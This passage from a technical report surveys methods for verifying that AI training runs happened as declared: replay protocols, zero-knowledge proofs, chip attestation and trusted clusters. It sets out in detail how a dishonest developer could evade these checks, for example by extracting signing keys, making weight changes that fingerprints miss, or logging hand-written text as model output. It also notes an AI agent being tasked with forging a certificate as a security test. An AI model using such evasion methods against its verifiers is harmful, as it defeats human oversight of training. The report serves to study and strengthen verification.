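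Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights. With the largest model split across two H100 GPUs and 1 percent of steps checked, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In a small test on the same hardware, the training loss was identical with and without the recording program.

The system detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace training data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The tests spread these changes evenly over the run. If a verifier checks 1 percent of steps at random, a prover that falsifies 250 steps has a 92 percent chance of being caught, but one that can fit all the undeclared data into a single step has a 1 percent chance.

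### The proof and the software

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes, and that a false run becomes less likely to pass with each false step. The second proof assumes that the verifier can be certain the recording program ran unaltered. A zero-knowledge virtual machine could provide that certainty by producing a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but Liu and Sharma did not use one in their tests because it would have been slower. They used an obfuscated program, whose code and keys are deliberately hard to read, and assumed that the prover could not copy, modify or imitate it.

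That is a large assumption, because the program runs on the prover's own computer. A prover that extracted the signing keys could write a certificate for training that never took place, and the verifier's checks would not detect it. The overhead of 1.19 is therefore for a system without the proven guarantee, and the overhead with the guarantee is unknown.

The recording program also runs in the same Python interpreter (the software that executes the code) as the prover's own code. It checks that nobody has changed its functions and blocks some dangerous commands, but the researchers describe this protection as "best-effort". They tested its security by telling an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional audit. The protection may be adequate for a public leaderboard of research results,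 the first use they propose, but a company or state could have a team of specialists spend months trying to defeat it.

Even with a trustworthy recording program, the proof gives little protection in the worst case. A prover could change the weights in a way the fingerprint misses and leave the optimizer state correct. Detection then depends on comparing one randomly chosen weight in each step selected for checking. If the prover changed a million of the 2.02 billion weights in one step, the guaranteed chance of detection would be about one in 200,000.

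Liu and Sharma tried this kind of attack on a model with 100 million weights, and the fingerprint changed detectably every time. It would not have changed in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors seem to have exposed the attack. This is useful experimental evidence, but a prover that corrected for the rounding might be harder to detect.

### Measuring the noise instead of removing it

*OVIG* is a protocol for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. It allows for hardware noise and measures it more carefully than the original proof-of-learning did. Before the job begins, someone replays a short stretch of honest training on several types of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. The tests used ten GPU types, including one from AMD.

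During an audit, the verifier replays a randomly chosen segment and computes the gradient at the replayed and reported checkpoints. It then compares the whole distribution of differences with the distribution from honest training, enlarged threefold as a safety margin. A large change to a few weights may barely affect a single overall distance, but it shows up among the largest differences in the distribution.

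In tests on language and image models, the check caught every segment in which the prover had skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, lowered the precision or altered the input. It rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest segments, even when the researchers used limits measured for a different dataset.

In a harder test, the prover had full knowledge of the check and, at each step, pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as it could without failing. With no check, 86 percent of these attacks succeeded on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. None succeeded under OVIG, even with segments of 2,000 steps. At that length, all succeeded against a check based on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning. The OVIG team built its own version of the weight-distance check, so an independent comparison would be worthwhile.

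SciCheck is for scientists who want to confirm one another's results. The verifier trains its own reference model to learn what normal gradient statistics look like. It then examines the statistics from the submitted run and replays ten random segments of 50 steps.

The replays accounted for nearly all the detection. They caught every run in which the forger had reversed some of the gradients or corrupted the training data. The statistical test could not detect any fabricated runs, because the forger had copied the statistics from real training. When a tenth of the run was fabricated, between 31 and 47 percent of forgeries passed both checks, mostly because none of the ten replays landed on a false segment. The researchers did not test forgers who design their logs to pass a replay.

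| | Liu and Sharma | *OVIG* | *SciCheck* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who replays the training | A program on the prover's machine | A committee of verifiers | One verifier |
| What the check compares | Weight fingerprints and optimizer state | Gradients | Gradient statistics and weights |
| Size of models in the tests | 100 million to 2.02 billion weights | Up to 4 billion weights, with only part of the model trained | 100,000 to 500,000 weights |
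| Reported cost | Up to 19% more training time | 14.3% more computation | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining |
| Main assumption | The prover can't forge the recording program | Most of the committee is honest | The verifier is honest |

The compute figures in the table are not directly comparable. OVIG's figure is for a modelled run of a million steps that trains only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, with five verifiers who each check 5 percent of the segments. The figure excludes the initial measurement of the noise. SciCheck takes more compute than retraining because the verifier has to train the reference model.

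### Making cheating unprofitable

A verifier that checks only 5 percent of a run will miss most isolated lies. OVIG compensates by requiring the prover to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) belongs to the same line of work, which aims to make cheating unprofitable instead of impossible. Ignoring the prover's fee and any savings on training, OVIG's formula requires a deposit of at least

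$$\frac{(1-p)\,V}{p-\eta}$$

where $V$ is what the prover would gain from a successful lie, $p$ is the chance of detecting it, and $\eta$ is the chance of rejecting an honest prover by mistake.

A deposit of about $500 was enough to deter cheating on the fine-tuning job in OVIG's tests, at a 5 percent audit rate. If a lie were worth $1 billion, with the same 5 percent chance of detection and a false rejection rate of 0.5 percent, the deposit would need to be about $21 billion. Deposits may work well for rented computing, but a state might not let anyone collect its deposit.

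### How far are these tests from the largest training runs?

Liu and Sharma measured their overhead on 100 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the test with their largest model used about $10^{18}$ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, about eight million times as many as that test.

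This gap makes the problem look somewhat harder than it is. The overhead is a percentage of each step, so a short test can roughly predict the overhead of a long run on the same machines. The number of chips is a more serious problem. When thousands of chips train one model, they add their gradients together over a network, and the order of addition depends on how the developer has arranged the chips. RepOps works only on a single GPU, and both Arun and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to later work.

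Liu and Sharma's method fits large clusters better because the replay uses the chips that did the original training. But hardware failures often interrupt large runs, and the method treats an abandoned run as a failure, so it would need a secure way to resume from a checkpoint. Without one, either honest developers would regularly fail or dishonest ones could fake crashes to get new random draws.

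A verifier that does its own replays also needs a large cluster, however few segments it checks. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and Adam's running averages would take 12 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Just holding them in memory would require 150 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The referee in Verde needs far less because it recomputes only one operation, but a second party still has to repeat the whole run on its own cluster.

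## Can training be proved without revealing the model or the data?

To replay a segment, a verifier needs the checkpoint at its start, the batches and the training code. These are among the most valuable things a developer owns. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as good as the finished model, and Shavit notes that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs. The training data may include private records, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that a trained model can itself leak examples it has memorized. A hospital might therefore have to withhold the weights even from an auditor it trusts.

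When rival states are involved, the verifier may work for the side that would gain most from a leak. Lawfare compares this to nuclear weapons inspections, in which human inspectors see sensitive equipment and can remember it afterwards. Strict inspection can also deter states from joining an agreement, and Shavit concludes from the history of arms control that the most stringent measures may make compliance less likely.

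A developer could avoid this exposure by proving mathematically that it did the training, by using chips that produce signed evidence of the training, or by opening the record only inside a computer that both sides trust.

### Turning a training step into equations

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For training, the statement is usually that weights matching one hash came from running a declared learning algorithm on data matching another hash. The verifier never sees the weights or the data. Many of these proofs are also succinct, meaning they are short and quick to check even when the computation was very long.

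The prover first has to express the training as equations in whole numbers. In the earlier one-weight example, a step on the example 4 with a learning rate of 0.1 moved the weight from 1 to 1.3. Counted in tenths, the old weight $w$ is 10, the example $x$ is 40 and the new weight $w'$ is 13. The step is correct exactly when

$$10\,w' = 9\,w + x$$

Both sides equal 130. The prover commits to the three numbers and proves that they satisfy the equation. If it had committed to an example of 50, the right-hand side would be 140, and the prover could not produce a valid proof.

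Rounding makes this harder. Another step on the same example should move the weight to 1.57, or 15.7 tenths. The prover has to round this to 16, and the equation balances only if it includes a remainder of 3. The proof must also show that the remainder is small, because otherwise the prover could report any weight it liked and call the difference rounding. Proof systems use numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock, so "small" has no built-in meaning. The prover therefore has to do extra work, either breaking the remainder into binary digits or showing that it appears in a list of permitted values.

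Functions such as exponentials and square roots cause a similar problem, since a few additions and multiplications can't express them exactly. The usual solution is a public table of inputs and outputs. The prover shows that its input and output appear together in a row of the table, without revealing which row. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a complete table for a function of one such number is manageable.

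Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of training, has a convenient shortcut. To check that $C = AB$, the verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

A wrong $C$ almost certainly fails. For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the test takes about $n^2$ operations instead of $n^3$. But it requires exact arithmetic. On a GPU, the two sides would add their terms in different orders and round differently, so even a correct product could fail.

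Most systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which behave like the tenths in the example. But *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) objects that the resulting proof covers a different computation from the one the GPU ran. That may be acceptable for checking a single answer from a model, but small differences build up over a training run.

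To cover many steps, the prover uses the commitments to show that each step starts with the weights the previous step produced. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can also prove that the check was done correctly. The proof for step 2 can therefore include a check of the proof for step 1, and so on until one short proof covers the whole run. The verifier then has less to check, but the prover still has to prove every step.

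### What have researchers managed to prove?

Early systems handled only very small models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, a 2023 paper by Sanjam Garg and colleagues, covered logistic regression, a simple method that classifies examples using a weighted sum of their inputs. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, could prove the training of VGG-11, an image classifier. According to Liang and colleagues, it took about 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, proving the 78,000-step image-classifier runs described earlier would take more than two years.

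*zkDL* (2023) reports proving times of less than a second per step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 examples. Kaizen's task uses VGG-11, which applies each of its filters at many positions in an image and so does far more arithmetic per weight than a plain network does. zkDL therefore wouldn't necessarily prove Kaizen's task hundreds of times faster.

Later systems can handle larger models than these, but only for a limited kind of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, a 2026 system that can prove one training step on a language model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. The step uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. For full training, the largest models they cite have tens of millions of weights.

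*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) extends proofs of LoRA fine-tuning to cover rules about the data. Before training, the developer commits to a manifest that lists the data sources, their licences, the preprocessing, and quotas for how much of each kind of data an epoch may use. For every step, the developer then proves that it drew the batch from the committed data according to the rules and updated the weights correctly. The batch selection can be public or hidden. Further proofs combine the step proofs into epoch proofs, and those into one certificate.

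The researchers report 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per step for sequences of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in under 0.2 seconds. The approximations that make the training easier to prove raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. These results need independent confirmation, particularly because the paper digresses at length into unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing.

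For some simple models, a prover could leave out the training history. If the loss has a single lowest point, a proof that the slope at the final weights is nearly zero shows that they are near that point, however the prover found them. A deep network's loss has many low points, so the same proof wouldn't identify the data or training that produced the weights.

Liang and colleagues also skip the training history, but prove how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from measuring the operations separately, not from proving a complete model at once.

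Despite its name, zkLLMPoT does not prove that any training took place, because someone with a stolen model could produce the same proof. It could still help a regulator check whether a model complies with a limit on benchmark performance, or measure how well the model predicts a suspicious text, without seeing the weights.

| System | What it proves | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
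| Kaizen | Full training | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| *zkDL* | Full training | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion weights, mostly frozen | About 250 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning under data rules | Language models, mostly frozen | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | Performance of the finished model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per evaluation, main operations only |

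Even a perfect proof of every training step would not rule out the data forging described earlier. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that has to retrain a model without a deleted record. If the developer can choose forged batches, each step and the proof will still be valid.

They prevent this by having the developer select batches with a verifiable random function, which produces random-looking output that the developer can't steer, along with a proof that others can check. This serves much the same purpose as the data-dependent seed that Choi and colleagues proposed. This method doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-duplicate of the deleted record, because any batch with the duplicate will have a similar effect on the model. Wang and colleagues therefore also make the developer prove how closely each example's update resembles that of the deleted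 record, so that the verifier can flag suspicious matches.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs could work for the largest models if the prover didn't have to prove everything. They cite an earlier estimate that proving a run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. Their paper presents a design for avoiding this overhead, but not a working system. The design covers the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

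Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification describes every operation in a training step, down to the order of additions, and stays private. During training, the developer publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step and links them in a chain. The verifier publishes a commitment to its random seed for the audit in advance and reveals the seed only once the chain is complete. The developer therefore can't know until then which steps the verifier will check, and the verifier can't change its selection later.

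All these hashes come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for a calculation that never took place. To prevent this, the design adds a device, owned by the auditor, that hashes the data passing between servers. The developer's record must match those hashes. The developer's own network cards could instead hash the data and sign the results, which is a weaker option but one that existing clusters could use sooner.

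The verifier asks for proofs of selected steps rather than the whole run. For each selected step, the developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs, and feeds the results into a proof program. The program first checks that these values match the published hashes. It then recalculates randomly chosen entries of each matrix product, because the shortcut for checking whole matrices doesn't work with GPU rounding. To handle the rounding, it splits every number into a sign, an exponent and significant digits, all whole numbers. One multiplication and addition then takes about 90 equations.

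If one percent of the entries are wrong, a check of 4,605 randomly chosen entries has about a one in $10^{20}$ chance of missing all the errors. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same number of checks will miss them all 63 percent of the time.

The design uses these checks in three ways.

*The genesis proof* happens before the main run. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one full training step on them from the committed initial weights. The developer published its hash before learning which documents the auditor would pick, so it can't prepare a false step in advance. The proof ties the specification to a real computation but doesn't verify later steps.

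*Step proofs* cover parts of the run that the auditor selects, such as one matrix multiplication, several consecutive layers or a complete step. They also show that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and that the new weights follow from the old weights and the gradient.

*Declared limits* are rules that the developer commits to before training, such as a maximum number of operations, no reinforcement learning, or a maximum share of documents that a public classifier may flag. The paper calls these "ex-ante attestations", although no hardware has to sign them. For a limit on computation, every step proof includes a running total:

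$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f_t \le F_{\max}$$

Here $F_t$ is the total after step $t$, $f_t$ is the number of operations in that step, and $F_{\max}$ is the declared limit. A developer that reached the limit could not produce a valid proof for another step.

The developer might try to stay under the limit by understating its computation, but the paper argues that this is fairly easy to catch. A wider model has weight matrices of the wrong shape, which the auditor would see on opening the committed weights. Extra training steps produce network traffic with no matching entry in the chain. If the developer secretly doubled its data, half of the data would be missing from the commitment, and seven random checks would expose this about 99 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion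 weights.

These checks assume that the initial weights are untrained, which the hash can't show. The researchers leave proof of a random start to a later version of the design. Until then, a verifier could require the developer to generate the initial weights from a known seed, as Choi and colleagues do.

### How much of this has anyone demonstrated?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much training slows when it is made repeatable. On eight H100 GPUs, they trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights using only deterministic operations. Training was 1.6 percent slower with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent slower with sequences of 8,192. These slowdowns are much smaller than those from RepOps, though RepOps solves the harder problem of making different types of chip produce the same results.

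The other main figures are estimates. The team expects a total slowdown of 2 to 10 percent, which it describes as "single-digit", at the scale of Llama 3.1. It expects a proof of one complete training step to take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the team's assumed training cost of $100 million, so the design relies on samples. An example audit with about 10,000 small checks and ten complete steps would cost about $326,000.

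Sampling can miss rare false steps, just as it can in ordinary replay. Checking 1,000 random steps will almost certainly expose a run in which one percent of the steps are false, but it has only a one percent chance of finding a single false step among 100,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call their scheme "detection-grade".

The design may also need more storage than its estimate of 81 terabytes for Llama 3.1, which covers only the weights from the last 100 steps. If the auditor waits until training has ended and can then choose any step, keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take about 81 petabytes. The alternatives are to recreate old steps exactly from occasional checkpoints, or to audit each stretch of training before the developer deletes its files.

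The team estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips. This depends on solving at least the hardest of the 13 open problems the paper lists.

The riskiest part is the proof of backpropagation, the procedure for calculating gradients. *zkDL* and Kaizen proved it in fixed-point arithmetic, but nobody has done so for a full language model with the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The researchers first aim to prove it for a model with one million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1. They say a fundamental obstacle at this step would force them to redesign the protocol.

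An auditor can't yet use the network witness to match traffic to the values the developer committed to, because Nvidia's communication software doesn't send data in a stable, documented format and many of the messages contain partial sums instead of finished results. The device also can't detect data passing between GPUs inside one server, where developers often split the calculations for a single layer. In the team's tests, making large transfers of this kind deterministic reduced their speed by 64 or 89 percent, depending on the method. A special routine might avoid this slowdown, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

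Repeatability gets harder with longer texts. The backward pass through a model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others, took 23 to 82 percent longer in deterministic mode, depending on the sequence length. The team's target is a slowdown of under 5 percent. Accidental hardware errors are also a problem in long runs, and the paper estimates that between 100 and 1,000 would go undetected in a run the size of Llama 3.1. A verifier that rejected every mismatch might therefore reject an honest developer, but excusing mismatches would let a dishonest developer blame cheating on hardware errors.

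The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. The method would have to support them to cover all leading models, since DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both work this way.

In a funding request, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), one of the paper's authors writes that if the project fails, the most likely reason is that every protocol turned out to be either too expensive or open to attack.

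### Can the chip vouch for the training?

Attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from the hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a private key stored in the chip. A verifier that trusts the manufacturer can use the signature to confirm that a genuine chip loaded that exact program.

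Hardware attestation takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip runs the program normally, without proving each calculation. It also avoids converting to fixed-point numbers. But a signature on the program doesn't identify the training data, so the program has to hash every batch and include the result in what the chip signs. Akgül and colleagues make a similar point and suggest using protected hardware to control access to the data and zero-knowledge proofs to check the updates. Attestation could also protect the recording program in Liu and Sharma's system, which currently relies on obfuscation.

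How far the signature can be trusted depends on who has the chip. If a developer rents computers from a cloud company that the verifier trusts, the developer never touches the hardware and would have to break the protection remotely. A developer that owns the chips can take them apart. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. One way is to extract the private key by measuring side effects of the chip's operation, such as power use. With the key, the developer could sign a statement about any program, including one that never ran.

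Shavit's remedy is to inspect a random sample of chips in person, because most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. The signature would then deter ordinary companies, while the inspections would be meant to catch a well-funded state. This makes attestation much more credible, but it requires letting inspectors into the data centre or sending them the chips.

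A state that checks a rival also has to consider whether the rival's chip company built in a way to turn off the protection. Shavit recommends open designs for the part of the chip that holds the keys, so that each side can look for backdoors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt one such design, Caliptra. But an open design doesn't guarantee that the factory followed it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard dependence on a few manufacturers as a serious weakness for any international agreement.

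Existing protection also doesn't cover everything a training run does. According to the same paper, Nvidia's Confidential Compute lacks both the interface and the speed to hash all the data moving between GPUs in a server.

### Opening the record inside a trusted cluster

The trusted cluster that Shavit proposes lets the verifier use ordinary replay without seeing the files. The cluster reports only whether the files match the hashes the developer handed over and whether the replay succeeded.

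The same cluster can check rules about the model or data. For example, it could run the final model on a benchmark and report only whether the score exceeds the agreed limit. The cluster is more flexible than a zero-knowledge proof, which would need new equations for each kind of test. It can also use methods that already work, such as the memorization tests and gradient comparisons described earlier, although their weaknesses remain.

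Harack and colleagues include such a facility, a "mutually verified data center", in one of their schemes for international agreements. They think that with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, but states would have to install specialized verification hardware in the data centres they want to monitor.

Building a cluster that two rivals trust may be the hardest part. The developer's side worries that a hidden transmitter or altered chip could leak the weights, while the verifier's side worries that altered hardware could approve a false transcript. Both sides therefore need to inspect the equipment, and neither can be alone with it afterwards. A neutral location may help with access, but the two sides would still have to agree on who makes the chips.

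The software is easier to inspect. Lawfare points out that both sides can examine a program down to the last byte and confirm that it outputs only what they agreed. This is an advantage over a human inspector. But even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, and thousands of queries may reveal a lot about a model, so both sides would need to agree on a limit.

Letting the developer inspect the software also conflicts with Shavit's suggestion that the verifier keep some tests secret, because a developer that examines every program before it accesses the model's weights will see the tests. The verifier can wait to reveal the program until the developer has committed to its transcript. That protects the test once, but the developer will know about it when preparing its next transcript.

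To keep the cluster small, Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, suggests that the developer use its own data centre to compute extra checkpoints within a segment, so that the cluster only has to test them. Shavit expects the cost of checking transcripts to grow in proportion to the developer's total computation, and thinks companies would accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent overhead.

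### Proving something about data that nobody reads

Zero-knowledge proofs, attestation and trusted clusters all check training against data the developer has committed to. The commitment is a hash, which fixes the data without revealing what they contain. If a developer commits to a collection of weapon designs and trains on it exactly as declared, every check will pass.

amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives an example of a claim that such tools might support: that training follows "some agreed training code and data". This works if both sides have already read the data or agreed on public sources. If the dataset is secret, they have to agree on a program that decides whether it is acceptable. A developer could run that program inside the trusted cluster, or prove the result in zero knowledge.

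The answer is then only as reliable as the program. If the developer has to stay under a declared limit on flagged documents, it could run the public classifier on its files beforehand and rewrite the ones that get flagged. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that finding forbidden meaning in a committed dataset is harder than checking computation and requires many more samples. The manifest of Akgül and colleagues has a similar limitation. Their proof can show that a developer stayed within its quota of licensed texts, but not that the licence labels are correct.

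An auditor who sees the real batches during a replay can at least read some of them and ask why they are there, which a private check doesn't allow. The two sides could let a neutral expert read a random sample inside the trusted cluster, but the expert, like a weapons inspector, would remember what was in it.

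## Do the checks work for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Most published protocols assume one long run over a dataset that exists before training starts. Language model developers usually follow that run with shorter ones: fine-tuning on selected examples, then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and software rewards the good ones. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples works like the earlier training, so a verifier can replay it the same way. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own training data during the run.

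Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because the data-dependent seed can't protect it. The developer already has the current weights when the model writes each answer, so the developer could write a text that pushes the weights in a chosen direction and log it as the model's output. A new seed for each batch would only set the order of texts the developer had already chosen.

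### One step of reinforcement learning

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a reinforcement learning run on a language model with 32 billion weights. Each round had three stages:

1. *Sampling.* The software drew 256 mathematics and programming problems, and copies of the model wrote 16 answers to each.
2. *Scoring.* A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran the code against tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, minus a small penalty for missing a target length.
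3. *Updating.* The software made answers that scored above average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely. It did this in eight gradient steps of 512 answers each.

The method behind the third stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all answers to the same problem. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the group contributes almost nothing to the update. Jaghouar and colleagues left such groups out and kept generating until they had a full batch.

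Details like these vary between developers. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains a model to gain higher privileges on Linux systems, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. A verifier that assumed the usual formula would compute different weights, so the transcript must include the exact update code.

### What the transcript has to record

Besides the usual checkpoints, code and settings, the transcript has to cover everything that went into the generated data.

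| Record | Can a verifier check it later? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the rule for choosing them | Yes, by repeating the draw from its seed |
| Outputs, including discarded ones, with sampling settings and seeds | Mostly, with the weights that generated them |
| Results of the reward code | Yes, if the code always gives the same result |
| Scores from a reward model | Yes, apart from rounding differences |
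| Responses from tools and simulated environments | Yes, if the developer saved the environment and it behaves the same way each time |
| Responses from a live website | No, because the site may have changed |
| Human ratings | No, because the same person may rate differently next time |

If the developer didn't have to log discarded outputs, it could generate many answers and log only those that suit it. Each logged answer would be genuine, but the log would misrepresent how the answers were selected. For the same reason, the developer shouldn't be free to choose the sampling seeds. A verifier could require it to compute them from the committed prompts, the previous checkpoint and a number that the verifier supplies.

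For websites and human ratings, the best available evidence is a record made at the time, preferably signed by the website or the rater. False ratings are a more serious problem than false web pages, because an invented rating doesn't have to fit anything else in the transcript and can directly reverse the direction of the update. If a developer invents a web page, the model's logged reply still has to be one the model would have written after reading it.

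Many developers replace human raters with a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built zero-knowledge proofs that a score came from a committed reward model. The proofs do not show that the model rewards the right things. For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Even at 50 seconds per proof, proving scores for the 4,096 answers in one INTELLECT-2 round would take about 57 hours on the same equipment, so a verifier could require proofs for only a sample. The conversion to whole numbers also changed the scores slightly, and the converted model ranked pairs of answers as the original did in 93.5 to 99 percent of cases.

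Storing every version of the weights may not take much space. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of a model's weights stay the same from one step to the next when stored in bfloat16. This format can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.01 would have to move by about 0.00004 for its stored value to change, but a typical reinforcement learning step moves it by about 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise copy, in which the small changes accumulate.

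They used this to send new weights to other machines as patches that list only the changed values. For models with 7 billion weights, a patch averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full set. A developer could store 1,000 versions in roughly 120 gigabytes instead of 14 terabytes. Each patch also contains a checksum of the resulting weights, which could serve as a commitment if the developer published it. These patches would let a verifier check the outputs, but replaying an update also requires the precise weights and the optimizer state.

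### Did the model write this output?

A verifier can check a finished text much faster than the model can write it, because writing requires a separate pass through the network for each token, while checking takes a single pass over the whole text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this speed difference to test whether a company that runs a model for others used the model it promised.

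After every 32 tokens, the company records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding noise affects large values least, and compresses them to 258 bytes. The verifier runs the text through the model and compares its own values with the recorded ones. It rejects the output if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size, or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

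These limits left a comfortable margin in the tests. Honest outputs had at most 28 mismatched exponents across different GPUs and software. When the researchers secretly told the model to praise tacos in every response, its outputs had at least 67. The method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision that they tried, with no false alarms.

Ong and colleagues expect the check to have much more trouble detecting slight updates to a fine-tuned model. This matters for training transcripts because successive versions of a model in reinforcement learning differ by just such updates, so an output might pass even if the wrong version generated it. Miahi and Belilovsky describe a similar check used on grail, a platform for decentralized reinforcement learning, that takes a fingerprint at every token. They say it stops workers from using outdated weights, but it has to tolerate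 differences between hardware.

The other weakness is that the fingerprint doesn't show how the tokens were chosen. A developer could write a text by hand, run it through the model, and record a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls such fingerprints proof of "reconstructability", not of authentic generation.

Their own method uses a shared random seed to check the choice of tokens. Common generation software picks the next token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Suppose the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0 and "dog" 1.5, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the software should pick "dog". If the log contains "cat" instead, the discrepancy is 0.3. Rounding errors can change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so discrepancies from honest generation are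 rare and small. The verifier averages the discrepancies over many tokens.

In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly identified a model secretly compressed to 4-bit numbers, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. Recording tokens and seeds adds no computation for the company. A second version compares compressed internal values and needs two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but it doesn't check how the company chose the tokens.

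Averaging can hide rare changes. In one test, the software ignored the model's scores for 1 percent of tokens and chose at random between the top two candidates. For one of the models, the average discrepancy did not reveal this when the baseline was honest outputs from several types of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues detected it by giving more weight to rare, large discrepancies. But they simulated accidental bugs, and a developer trying to steer its training would choose the altered tokens carefully.

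Repeating a run exactly would remove this room for forgery. Batch-invariant kernels can make this possible on fixed hardware. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes another method, which generates text at normal speed, replays the tokens with a fixed order of arithmetic, and goes back to correct any mismatch. This is practical because few tokens differ between runs, although a single different token can change everything after it.

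*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant of the cryptographic proof that needs less computation. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but each check is more likely to miss a false calculation. The method suits a verifier that can make many checks, such as an auditor of a long training run.

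### When generation and training fall out of step

Developers often generate outputs with one program and train with another, because specialized generation software can be up to 12 times as fast. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. Jaghouar and colleagues found the probabilities from their generation software, vLLM, too unstable to use, so they recomputed them on the training machines. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for one model, switching between vLLM and another program made about as much difference as storing some of the model's working values at lower precision. They considered the difference between the programs too large to accept as noise.

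The mismatch between the generation software and the training software affects training because the update depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its old one. If the generation software computes 0.50 and the training software computes 0.52 from the same weights, the ratio is 1.04 instead of 1. A verifier therefore has to know which program computed each probability.

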